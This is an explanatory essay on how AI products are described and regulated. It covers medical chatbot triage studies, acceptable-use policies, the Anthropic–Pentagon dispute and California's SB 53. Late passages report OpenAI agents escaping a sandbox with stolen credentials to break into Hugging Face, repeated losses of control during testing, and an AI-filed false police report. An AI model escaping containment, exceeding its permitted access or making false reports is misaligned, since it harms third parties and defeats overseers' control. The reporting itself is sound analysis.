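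US device law gives companies a reason to be vague about what their chatbots are for. Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot. One advertises that it works out what is causing people's symptoms, and tests it on thousands of cases. The other promises to help people "feel informed" and disclaims diagnosis. The first company has probably made a device and taken on the costs of regulation, while the second can hope the FDA will tolerate its product, even though customers type the same questions into both. The EU's AI Act puts honest makers of recruitment software at a similar disadvantage.

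### Disclaimed advice and disappearing disclaimers

A developer can also put the restriction in the model's instructions, but the model may not follow it. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 in 2024. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation and must not give specific directives on diagnosis or treatment, especially in emergencies. They asked first about preventive care, then about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose. They ran each of five scenarios five times, so each model gave 25 answers about emergencies.

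Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the rules. In emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time, and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time. Adding 48 examples from FDA guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow instructions better, but the result suggests that instructions alone may not be enough to keep a model within its stated purpose.

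Device-like advice can be good advice. Some of the answers told a bystander to call an ambulance or give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. A chatbot that withheld this to stay outside device law would be more dangerous. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept because they list aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

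Models have become less likely to mention their limits. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 commonly searched medical questions and 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. In early 2025 they submitted each item three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

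| Year of the models' release | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline in disclaimers is clear for questions, although the starting figure comes from one model. The figures for images are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but Google's 2025 model included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Averaging their results for the four 2025 models gives about 10%, which is a much smaller fall than they report.

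They also didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer that told someone to go straight to hospital could be recorded as having none. That advice may do more good than a sentence about the model's qualifications. Even in 2022, disclaimers weren't concentrated where mistakes are most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of answers on mental health but only 0.3% on drug safety and interactions.

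If newer products follow this pattern, a disclaimer on a launch page or in the terms may protect the company while the person reading an answer sees no warning. The study predates ChatGPT Health, and the researchers connected to the models directly, so it can't show whether this is true of that product or of apps that display a warning beside the chat.

### Testing a model against a named use

A developer has to choose a task before it can test how well its chatbot performs. One possible task is triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care. OpenAI doesn't list triage among the purposes of ChatGPT Health, but it wrote that physicians helped shape how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician. People will also ask the chatbot how urgently they need care, whatever the launch post says.

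Most users will have no medical training, and many won't have test results available, so the test cases should include ordinary descriptions of symptoms. They should also include enough rare emergencies to measure how the chatbot handles them.

Next, the developer has to define failure. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than a person needs, and over-triage means recommending more. The developer has to report both, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency. The two also need separate figures, because under-triage can kill someone, while over-triage usually wastes time and money, and a single accuracy figure would hide how many errors were of each kind.

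Test conditions should also be realistic. Doctors ask questions before they give advice, and a good chatbot may do the same, so its performance in a test that allows only one message could be quite different from its performance in ordinary use.

OpenAI's own test, HealthBench, is closer to what people want from a chatbot than a medical exam would be. OpenAI's 2025 paper on the test describes 5,000 health conversations, each with a list of what physicians thought a good answer should or shouldn't contain. Another AI model marks the answers against the lists. OpenAI says it has worked with more than 260 physicians, and that the marking covers safety and appropriate escalation of care.

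However, an overall HealthBench score is the share of available points a model earns, so it is hard to base a decision on. An answer could earn most of its points by explaining asthma clearly and accurately, yet still advise a patient who needs urgent care to wait until tomorrow. In its launch post, OpenAI used HealthBench to support the claim that the model performs well on tasks such as explaining laboratory results, but it gave neither a score nor an error rate for each task.

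### How often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies

The first large independent test followed almost immediately. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product between 9 and 11 January. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as blood tests, making 60 patient descriptions. They varied each description in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who said it was nothing serious, which produced 960 answers. Three physicians had decided in advance how urgent each case was.

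ChatGPT Health did best on cases of moderate urgency, giving the right advice 93% of the time when a patient needed to see a doctor within weeks. When the patient could safely stay at home, it recommended too much care in 83 of 128 answers (65%), though it never sent them to an emergency department. In emergencies, it recommended too little care in 33 of 64 answers (52%), telling people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

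The 52% figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers. The error rate across both sets is 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in real life, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it.

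The researchers also made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how these restrictions affected the results in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they gave the same 60 descriptions, without the 16 variations, to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

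With the original wording and format, the six models under-triaged emergencies in 17% of their answers. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but asked for a single-letter answer, it fell to 21%.

The free-form answers help explain the jump. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised people to check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The AI judges often scored this as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed a small sample of answers thought the advice on the two most disputed cases was appropriate and safe. The physician also disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma case could only be an emergency.

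Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore make a good case against quoting 52% as the product's failure rate. But they haven't shown that ChatGPT Health is safe. They didn't test it, and a frightened person may not follow a plan with several conditions. They recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it scripted answers before scoring its advice. This seems the most useful improvement, since 37% of the free answers included at least one question for the patient.

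Another finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues is harder to blame on the scoring. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the description contained only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results. Normal blood tests don't make a suicidal person safer, so this is a clear fault that OpenAI could try to fix. An overall triage accuracy figure would not have revealed it.

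*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three other chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Its reporting is more useful because it separates under-triage from over-triage and gives results for high-risk cases on their own. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 answers on high-risk cases, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11.

| Test | System | Emergency or high-risk answers that recommended too little care |
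|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, main test | ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 0 of 128 |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, original format | Six general-purpose models | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, patient's words and free answers | Six general-purpose models | 50% |
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) |

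Users can't count on a chatbot to warn them when it is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers gave each chatbot 112 descriptions of psychiatric patients and asked it to rate its confidence. The chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were, and expressed high confidence every time.

Unlike these tests, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) had real people describe symptoms. It randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through ten medical scenarios with a chatbot or with a source of their choice. According to the urgent-care journal JUCM, the models assessed the scenarios accurately on their own, but people who used them made no better decisions than those who used traditional sources. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o. Newer ones may be better at drawing out the relevant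 details, but a developer would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

The same method works outside medicine. For OpenAI's GDPval (2025), experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied realistic tasks, mostly office work such as writing reports and preparing spreadsheets. Other professionals compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. An accountant choosing a model should look at the accounting results, since an average over all 44 occupations could hide a weakness there.

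### What Microsoft can claim about diagnosis

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, that tested the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials did so 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

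Dismissing these large differences because the patients were simulated would be underclaiming. Microsoft can fairly say that its system diagnosed these cases much more accurately than the physicians did. The results are also a good reason to try the system in hospitals, with doctors checking its conclusions.

The study's results don't justify Microsoft advertising that its AI diagnoses patients better than doctors. The doctors' 36% accuracy was on the hardest cases, so it doesn't show how often a family doctor correctly diagnoses a common complaint such as a cough. The result for more typical emergency cases is more relevant to most hospitals, but those cases were simulated too, and a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the doctor's questions. The study also can't support claims about Copilot, a different product with different users.

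Microsoft would need to test the finished product with the patients and staff it is meant for before making the broader claim. The company would have to measure whether the diagnoses were correct, whether people got the right care sooner, and how much harm unnecessary tests caused.

American device law makes it awkward for a developer to advertise that its product can diagnose illness. If Microsoft advertised MAI-DxO to the public this way, the advertisement would be evidence that the company intended the product as a medical device, however good the supporting study. A competitor with no study could sell a chatbot for "health information" that answers the same questions.

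## Acceptable-use policies: listing forbidden purposes

Many developers of general-purpose models seldom commit to what a model is for, but they list forbidden uses in an acceptable-use policy. For example, a company that won't advertise its chatbot for diagnosing illness can still forbid people to use it that way.

### Why developers prefer prohibitions

A list of forbidden uses suits a company that sells a general-purpose model, because every use not on the list stays available. If Anthropic named translation and programming as Claude's purposes, someone who wanted help with a wedding speech might look elsewhere, whereas a ban on fraud doesn't turn away honest customers.

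Banning a use also takes less work than naming a purpose. A developer that says its model is for tutoring invites people to ask how well it tutors, and needs a test to answer them. Few people ask for similar evidence when a developer bans scam emails. Naming a purpose can also bring legal duties, as it does for medical devices, whereas a ban tends to move responsibility to the user. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a survey of 30 developers, argues that the largest companies choose their bans mainly to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require users to cover any claims against Meta that arise from their use of the model.

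These policies don't help much with mistaken use. A lawyer could read an entire policy and still not know that the model invents cases.

A few developers in the survey did the reverse. EleutherAI, a research group, had no acceptable-use policy for GPT-NeoX-20B, but wrote in the model card that the model was mainly for research and "not a product". Klyman suggests that developers of research models may avoid banning uses because bans could deter people from attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

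### How a policy is meant to bind

Developers make an acceptable-use policy binding by putting it in a contract. A model card isn't a contract, so the out-of-scope uses it lists don't bind anyone.

The contract for a hosted chatbot is the terms of service that users accept when they open an account. The company can then monitor conversations, limit how many requests a user makes, or close the account. It has to prove only that the user broke the terms, not that they committed a crime.

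For an open-weight model, the contract is the licence that comes with the download. A developer that sued to enforce it might lose, because most of these licences rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model. Klyman also cites an argument that a developer can't sue someone who got the model from another licensee. Even so, Klyman expects most companies to obey these licences, since their lawyers don't want to find out how a court would rule.

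Developers can also build the policy into the model. OpenAI removed some erotic material from GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. This affects even people who have never read the policy, but a model can't always recognise a forbidden use, such as ranking job applicants. A model that refuses too readily annoys honest users, so Anthropic tested how often Claude 3 turned down harmless requests.

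Enforcement is harder for companies that distribute other developers' models. At the time of the survey, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Amazon itself. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the categories Klyman compared. Amazon would therefore have had to enforce several quite different policies, and Klyman found little evidence that distributors had built the tools to do so.

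### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman collected the policies in spring 2024. Twelve of the 30 developers had published their main model's weights. Klyman read each policy line by line and identified 127 kinds of prohibited use.

| Prohibited use | Policies that named it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Violating privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
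| Harming children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

All 30 policies also banned unlawful content, so even those that didn't mention child abuse prohibited it. But 22 explicitly barred people from building a competing service with the model or training other models on its output, slightly more than the number that explicitly named harm to children.

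Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Open developers averaged 24.5 and closed ones 20. Klyman suggests that open developers may list more because many of them share standard licences with long lists, or because a developer gives up little by adding a ban it has no way to enforce.

Longer lists were not necessarily clearer. Meta prohibited using Llama 2 for the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" where this risked death or injury, but didn't define heavy machinery. Klyman points out that a robotics company turning spoken instructions into commands for a robot might break this rule. AI21 Labs set a much more precise rule, which customers can check they are following. It told them not to automatically post its model's output on any public site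 where more than 100 people might see it.

Developers disclosed very little about how they enforced their policies. Of the 14 developers that took part in a transparency exercise, ten gave some general details, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they explained their decisions to the affected users. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its policy for generative AI.

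Disclosure has improved somewhat since then. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish reports on accounts they have closed for fraud, hacking or political manipulation, and Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it has banned. These reports show that the companies enforce their policies, but can't show how much misuse they failed to notice.

Open-weight models have changed less. Chae and colleagues checked popular ones in 2026 and found that only about a fifth had an acceptable-use policy. This suggests that the 30 developers Klyman studied were never typical.

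The most visible changes have been to rules on military use. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses, and later that year Meta made an exception to its own ban.

### Llama and two armies

Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had nonetheless adapted an early Llama model for military use. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. In a June 2024 paper, the researchers described training the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer military questions. They called it ChatBIT and hoped to use it for intelligence work and planning. Reuters couldn't confirm how capable it was, and the paper doesn't show that any soldier used it.

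Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also called a single outdated version of Llama irrelevant to the competition between the United States and China. Both statements may be true, but Meta had no way to stop the researchers. They had the weights, and an American company has little hope of enforcing a software licence against the Chinese army. Outsiders apparently found out only because the researchers published a paper.

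Three days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American defence and national-security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The ChatBIT news may have affected the timing, but Meta had probably started arranging this before it broke, since the announcement named more than a dozen partner companies.

The exception is also indirect evidence that the ban had some effect. A defence contractor that didn't care about Meta's licence could have downloaded Llama and said nothing. That Meta and its partners wanted formal permission suggests that the contractors' lawyers took the ban seriously. The ban had therefore probably restrained American companies, which Meta was willing to supply, more than it had restrained the Chinese army.

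### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic responded differently when a customer, the US Defense Department, objected to its exclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion in the case, Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national-security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

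In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Amodei refused on 26 February.

In a public statement that day, Amodei defended the weapons exclusion by saying that current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons, and the surveillance exclusion by arguing that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The weapons exclusion rests on a judgment about performance, much like an out-of-scope entry in a model card, so Anthropic could drop it if tests showed that a later model was reliable enough. But a better model would widen the gap between the law and what AI makes possible in surveillance.

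The government's main argument was about control. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that the military needs "full access" to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. At a hearing in May, a government lawyer said Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. She added that the software might contain restrictions the government didn't know about.

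A military has good reason to reject the contract, because a commander can't plan an operation around software that may refuse to take part. That is a weaker reason for punishing the supplier. Besides looking for another supplier, the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March. According to Clearinghouse's record of the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, this designation lets the government exclude companies that could expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and told its other contractors not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor.

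Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Blocks the government's measures for the time being | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic and blocks the measures permanently | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation by two votes to one |
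| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under California judge Rita Lin's ruling, the Pentagon may decide that Anthropic's restrictions make Claude unsuitable and buy something else. But it may not punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies to cut ties with the company or forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

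The Washington court, considering a different law, deferred more to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing work the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that this gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

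The case was still open in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from defence work and keep it out, while Lin's order blocks the wider measures.

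Katsas's reasoning creates a problem for any developer with an acceptable-use policy. A ban is more effective when the developer can build it into the model, but the court accepted that ability as grounds for calling the developer a security risk. Clearly documenting every built-in restriction would address the complaint about hidden ones, though it wouldn't satisfy a customer that wants no restrictions beyond those in the law.

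It is hard to tell how much the exclusions cost Anthropic. The company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But according to the April order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Amodei had publicly said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. He had also told employees that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that their app had reached second place in the App Store.

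### Removing hacking from the training data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to limit the model itself. It introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, but kept material that taught general programming. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

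Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test in which a model must find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the previous model's score as 33.3%, so removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over that model. This isn't very surprising, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it has learned much of what it needs to find the flaws.

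The cuts look more worthwhile when K3.1 Pro is compared with DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the tasks by Moonshot's count. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the cuts, but scores slightly below it with them. On this test, Moonshot therefore met its aim of not giving attackers anything better than they could already download, though the cuts did little to make the model harmless.

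A licence clause against hacking would have left attackers with the version that scored 90.5%. Moonshot instead weakened the model for everyone who downloads it, including defenders and people who would have ignored the clause. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, particularly old programs that get little attention. A weaker model will miss some of the flaws those organisations want to fix. A written ban can exempt defenders, but it relies on attackers to admit that they are attackers.

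The cut may not last, either, because Moonshot can't recall the weights and other people can train them further, as the Chinese researchers did with Llama.

### Attackers, careless users and powerful customers

A written policy helps against attackers mainly when a company hosts the model. It gives the company clear grounds for closing an account and a list of requests to train the model to refuse. Klyman cites many studies in which researchers got around such refusals, so hosted models are not secure. But an attacker using a hosted model risks losing access, unlike someone running a downloaded copy.

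Careless users are easier to help if they see the rule. Klyman notes that most people don't want to produce prohibited content and may follow a policy even if nobody enforces it. But someone who uses a phone assistant, a search engine and a separate chatbot may be subject to three different policies and break one by accident. This person sees a refusal at the right moment, and an explanation of what the model does badly would help more than another ban.

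Some users shouldn't be held responsible for breaking a policy. Many policies prohibit content about self-harm, which makes sense when applied to someone who wants to spread it online. But a person in distress may technically break the same rule by asking a chatbot for help, and in that case the model's answer is what matters.

The people most likely to obey a ban may also have good reasons for an exception. Five of the developers in Klyman's survey restricted content about illegal drugs. A charity that teaches people to avoid overdoses may have to find another tool because of such a restriction, even though a drug dealer can ignore it. Developers could reduce this problem by openly granting exceptions to groups with a legitimate need.

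Large customers are currently best placed to get exceptions, because companies can negotiate looser terms in private and individual users can't. A developer's public policy may therefore not describe what its biggest customers are allowed to do. Meta announced its exception for the American military, but when a developer makes no such announcement, outsiders can't tell whether a ban on weapons work or surveillance applies to the organisations most capable of either.

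Anthropic showed that a developer can refuse even a very powerful customer. It kept both exclusions, and the Pentagon responded by dropping Claude. But the refusal covers only Anthropic's own models. If another developer accepts "any lawful use", the Pentagon can use that company's model for the same surveillance, unless Congress outlaws it.

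## Frontier models: California's disclosure law and its suit against OpenAI

While an acceptable-use policy sets rules for customers, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the developers of the most powerful models, known as frontier models. These developers must publish what each new model is for and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, partly over what the company had told the public about its safety precautions. The suit relies mainly on older laws.

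Frontier developers can exaggerate how well they contain their models during testing, as well as what the models can do. A customer who tries legal research software can discover that it finds the right case less often than the seller claimed, but no customer is in a position to check a developer's claims about containment.

### What developers have to publish

SB 53 is the smaller successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

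The law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that all frontier developers must publish a transparency report and that large ones have further duties. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish each new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use | All frontier developers |
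| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large developers |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Large developers |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | All frontier developers |

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to state "the intended uses of the frontier model" but lets them decide how much detail to give. The same law defines the models it covers partly by their generality, so developers must list intended uses for models that have no fixed purpose.

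A developer could comply with the law by writing "coding, research and writing", which nobody can test. The developer has no legal reason to prefer an entry such as "fixing bugs in existing software so that its maintainers accept the change", which a tester could check by submitting a hundred fixes and counting how many the maintainers accepted.

SB 53 requires large developers to report results only on catastrophic risks, so a report can comply with the law without saying how well the model performs its intended tasks. Voluntary system cards often omit this too, and the law lets developers put the required information in those cards.

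Still, the law improves on the EU's code of practice by requiring developers to publish their models' intended uses, which the code only encourages. Anyone, including a journalist, can then compare those uses with the developer's advertisements.

### Misleading statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation.

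SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. So a developer that falsely advertised its chatbot as an excellent tax adviser would not break this part of the law, though it might break ordinary advertising law.

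The first public dispute came less than six weeks after the law took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level of risk and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards.

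OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The accusation remains an allegation.

The dispute shows a weakness in a law that holds companies to their own promises. If a framework has two plausible readings, a developer can choose the easier one and defend it as reasonable. SB 53 partly makes up for this. A large developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

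### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes how they escaped from a sandbox, a test environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the outside world. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

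No person had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, so this was neither mistaken nor malicious use, and a better list of intended uses would hardly have helped.

Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 didn't cover the attack either. The law requires transparency reports when a developer releases a model, and OpenAI was still testing the models involved. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill Newsom vetoed, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

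OpenAI had opposed SB 53. By late August it was asking California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the state alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. No court has yet decided whether his allegations are true.

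The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts what OpenAI allegedly told the public with what the state believes happened.

| What OpenAI allegedly assured the public | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
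| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out | The test environment was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed safeguards during experiments and broke its own internal policies |

The left-hand column follows the state's summary, but OpenAI's exact words will matter in court. "Constant oversight" is a factual claim that the state could disprove with a log showing that nobody was watching. "Appropriate safeguards" is much harder to disprove, because OpenAI can argue that its safeguards seemed appropriate in June and looked inadequate only after July.

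The state attributes the figure of 80 to OpenAI itself, which makes it look like the strongest evidence in the table, but its meaning depends on what OpenAI counted. Losses of control might include both an agent opening a forbidden web page and an agent taking over a server, and only the second would show that a sandbox was dangerously weak.

The first of the suit's two legal grounds is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To win on deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

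The second ground is public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act against conditions that harm or endanger the community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure and anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. This claim is about conduct, so OpenAI's public statements matter much less. If OpenAI had announced in June that its sandboxes leaked, the deception claim would be very weak, but the nuisance claim would probably be stronger because OpenAI would have admitted knowing of the danger.

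The complaint's title page cites these two laws but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still become part of the case. But the older law suits Bonta better because it has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion and no general exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The suit seeks smaller penalties, though. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each of those defendants would owe $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, which could cost the company much more than the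 penalties.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing similar behaviour.

Some evidence supports the first point. That month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also lists incidents at companies other than OpenAI, including a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly submitted to Philadelphia police. The groups face a harder task than Bonta because private parties can sue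 under this law only if they have lost money or property.

But a lab can still be dishonest about a problem that every lab shares. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the fact that Google's agents also escape doesn't affect the deception claim. Pusateri's list of improvements also does little to answer the state's complaint, which is largely about what OpenAI said and did before the attack. Pusateri didn't address whether those assurances were true, but he was replying to journalists, and OpenAI may address that question in court.

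### A perfect score and its conditions

Describing a model accurately is difficult even when nobody disputes the facts. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test set in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%.

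ARC Prize verified that result, but the model used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of the model.

A setup is the software around a model. It can determine how the model sees the environment and what it remembers of its earlier moves, so changing the setup can greatly change the same model's score. The statement "GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3" is true, but it leaves out the setup, which a buyer needs to know.

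The omission matters most in comparisons. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Someone who compared that with 100% would think OpenAI's model was far ahead, even though Claude scored almost nine points higher on the same setup.

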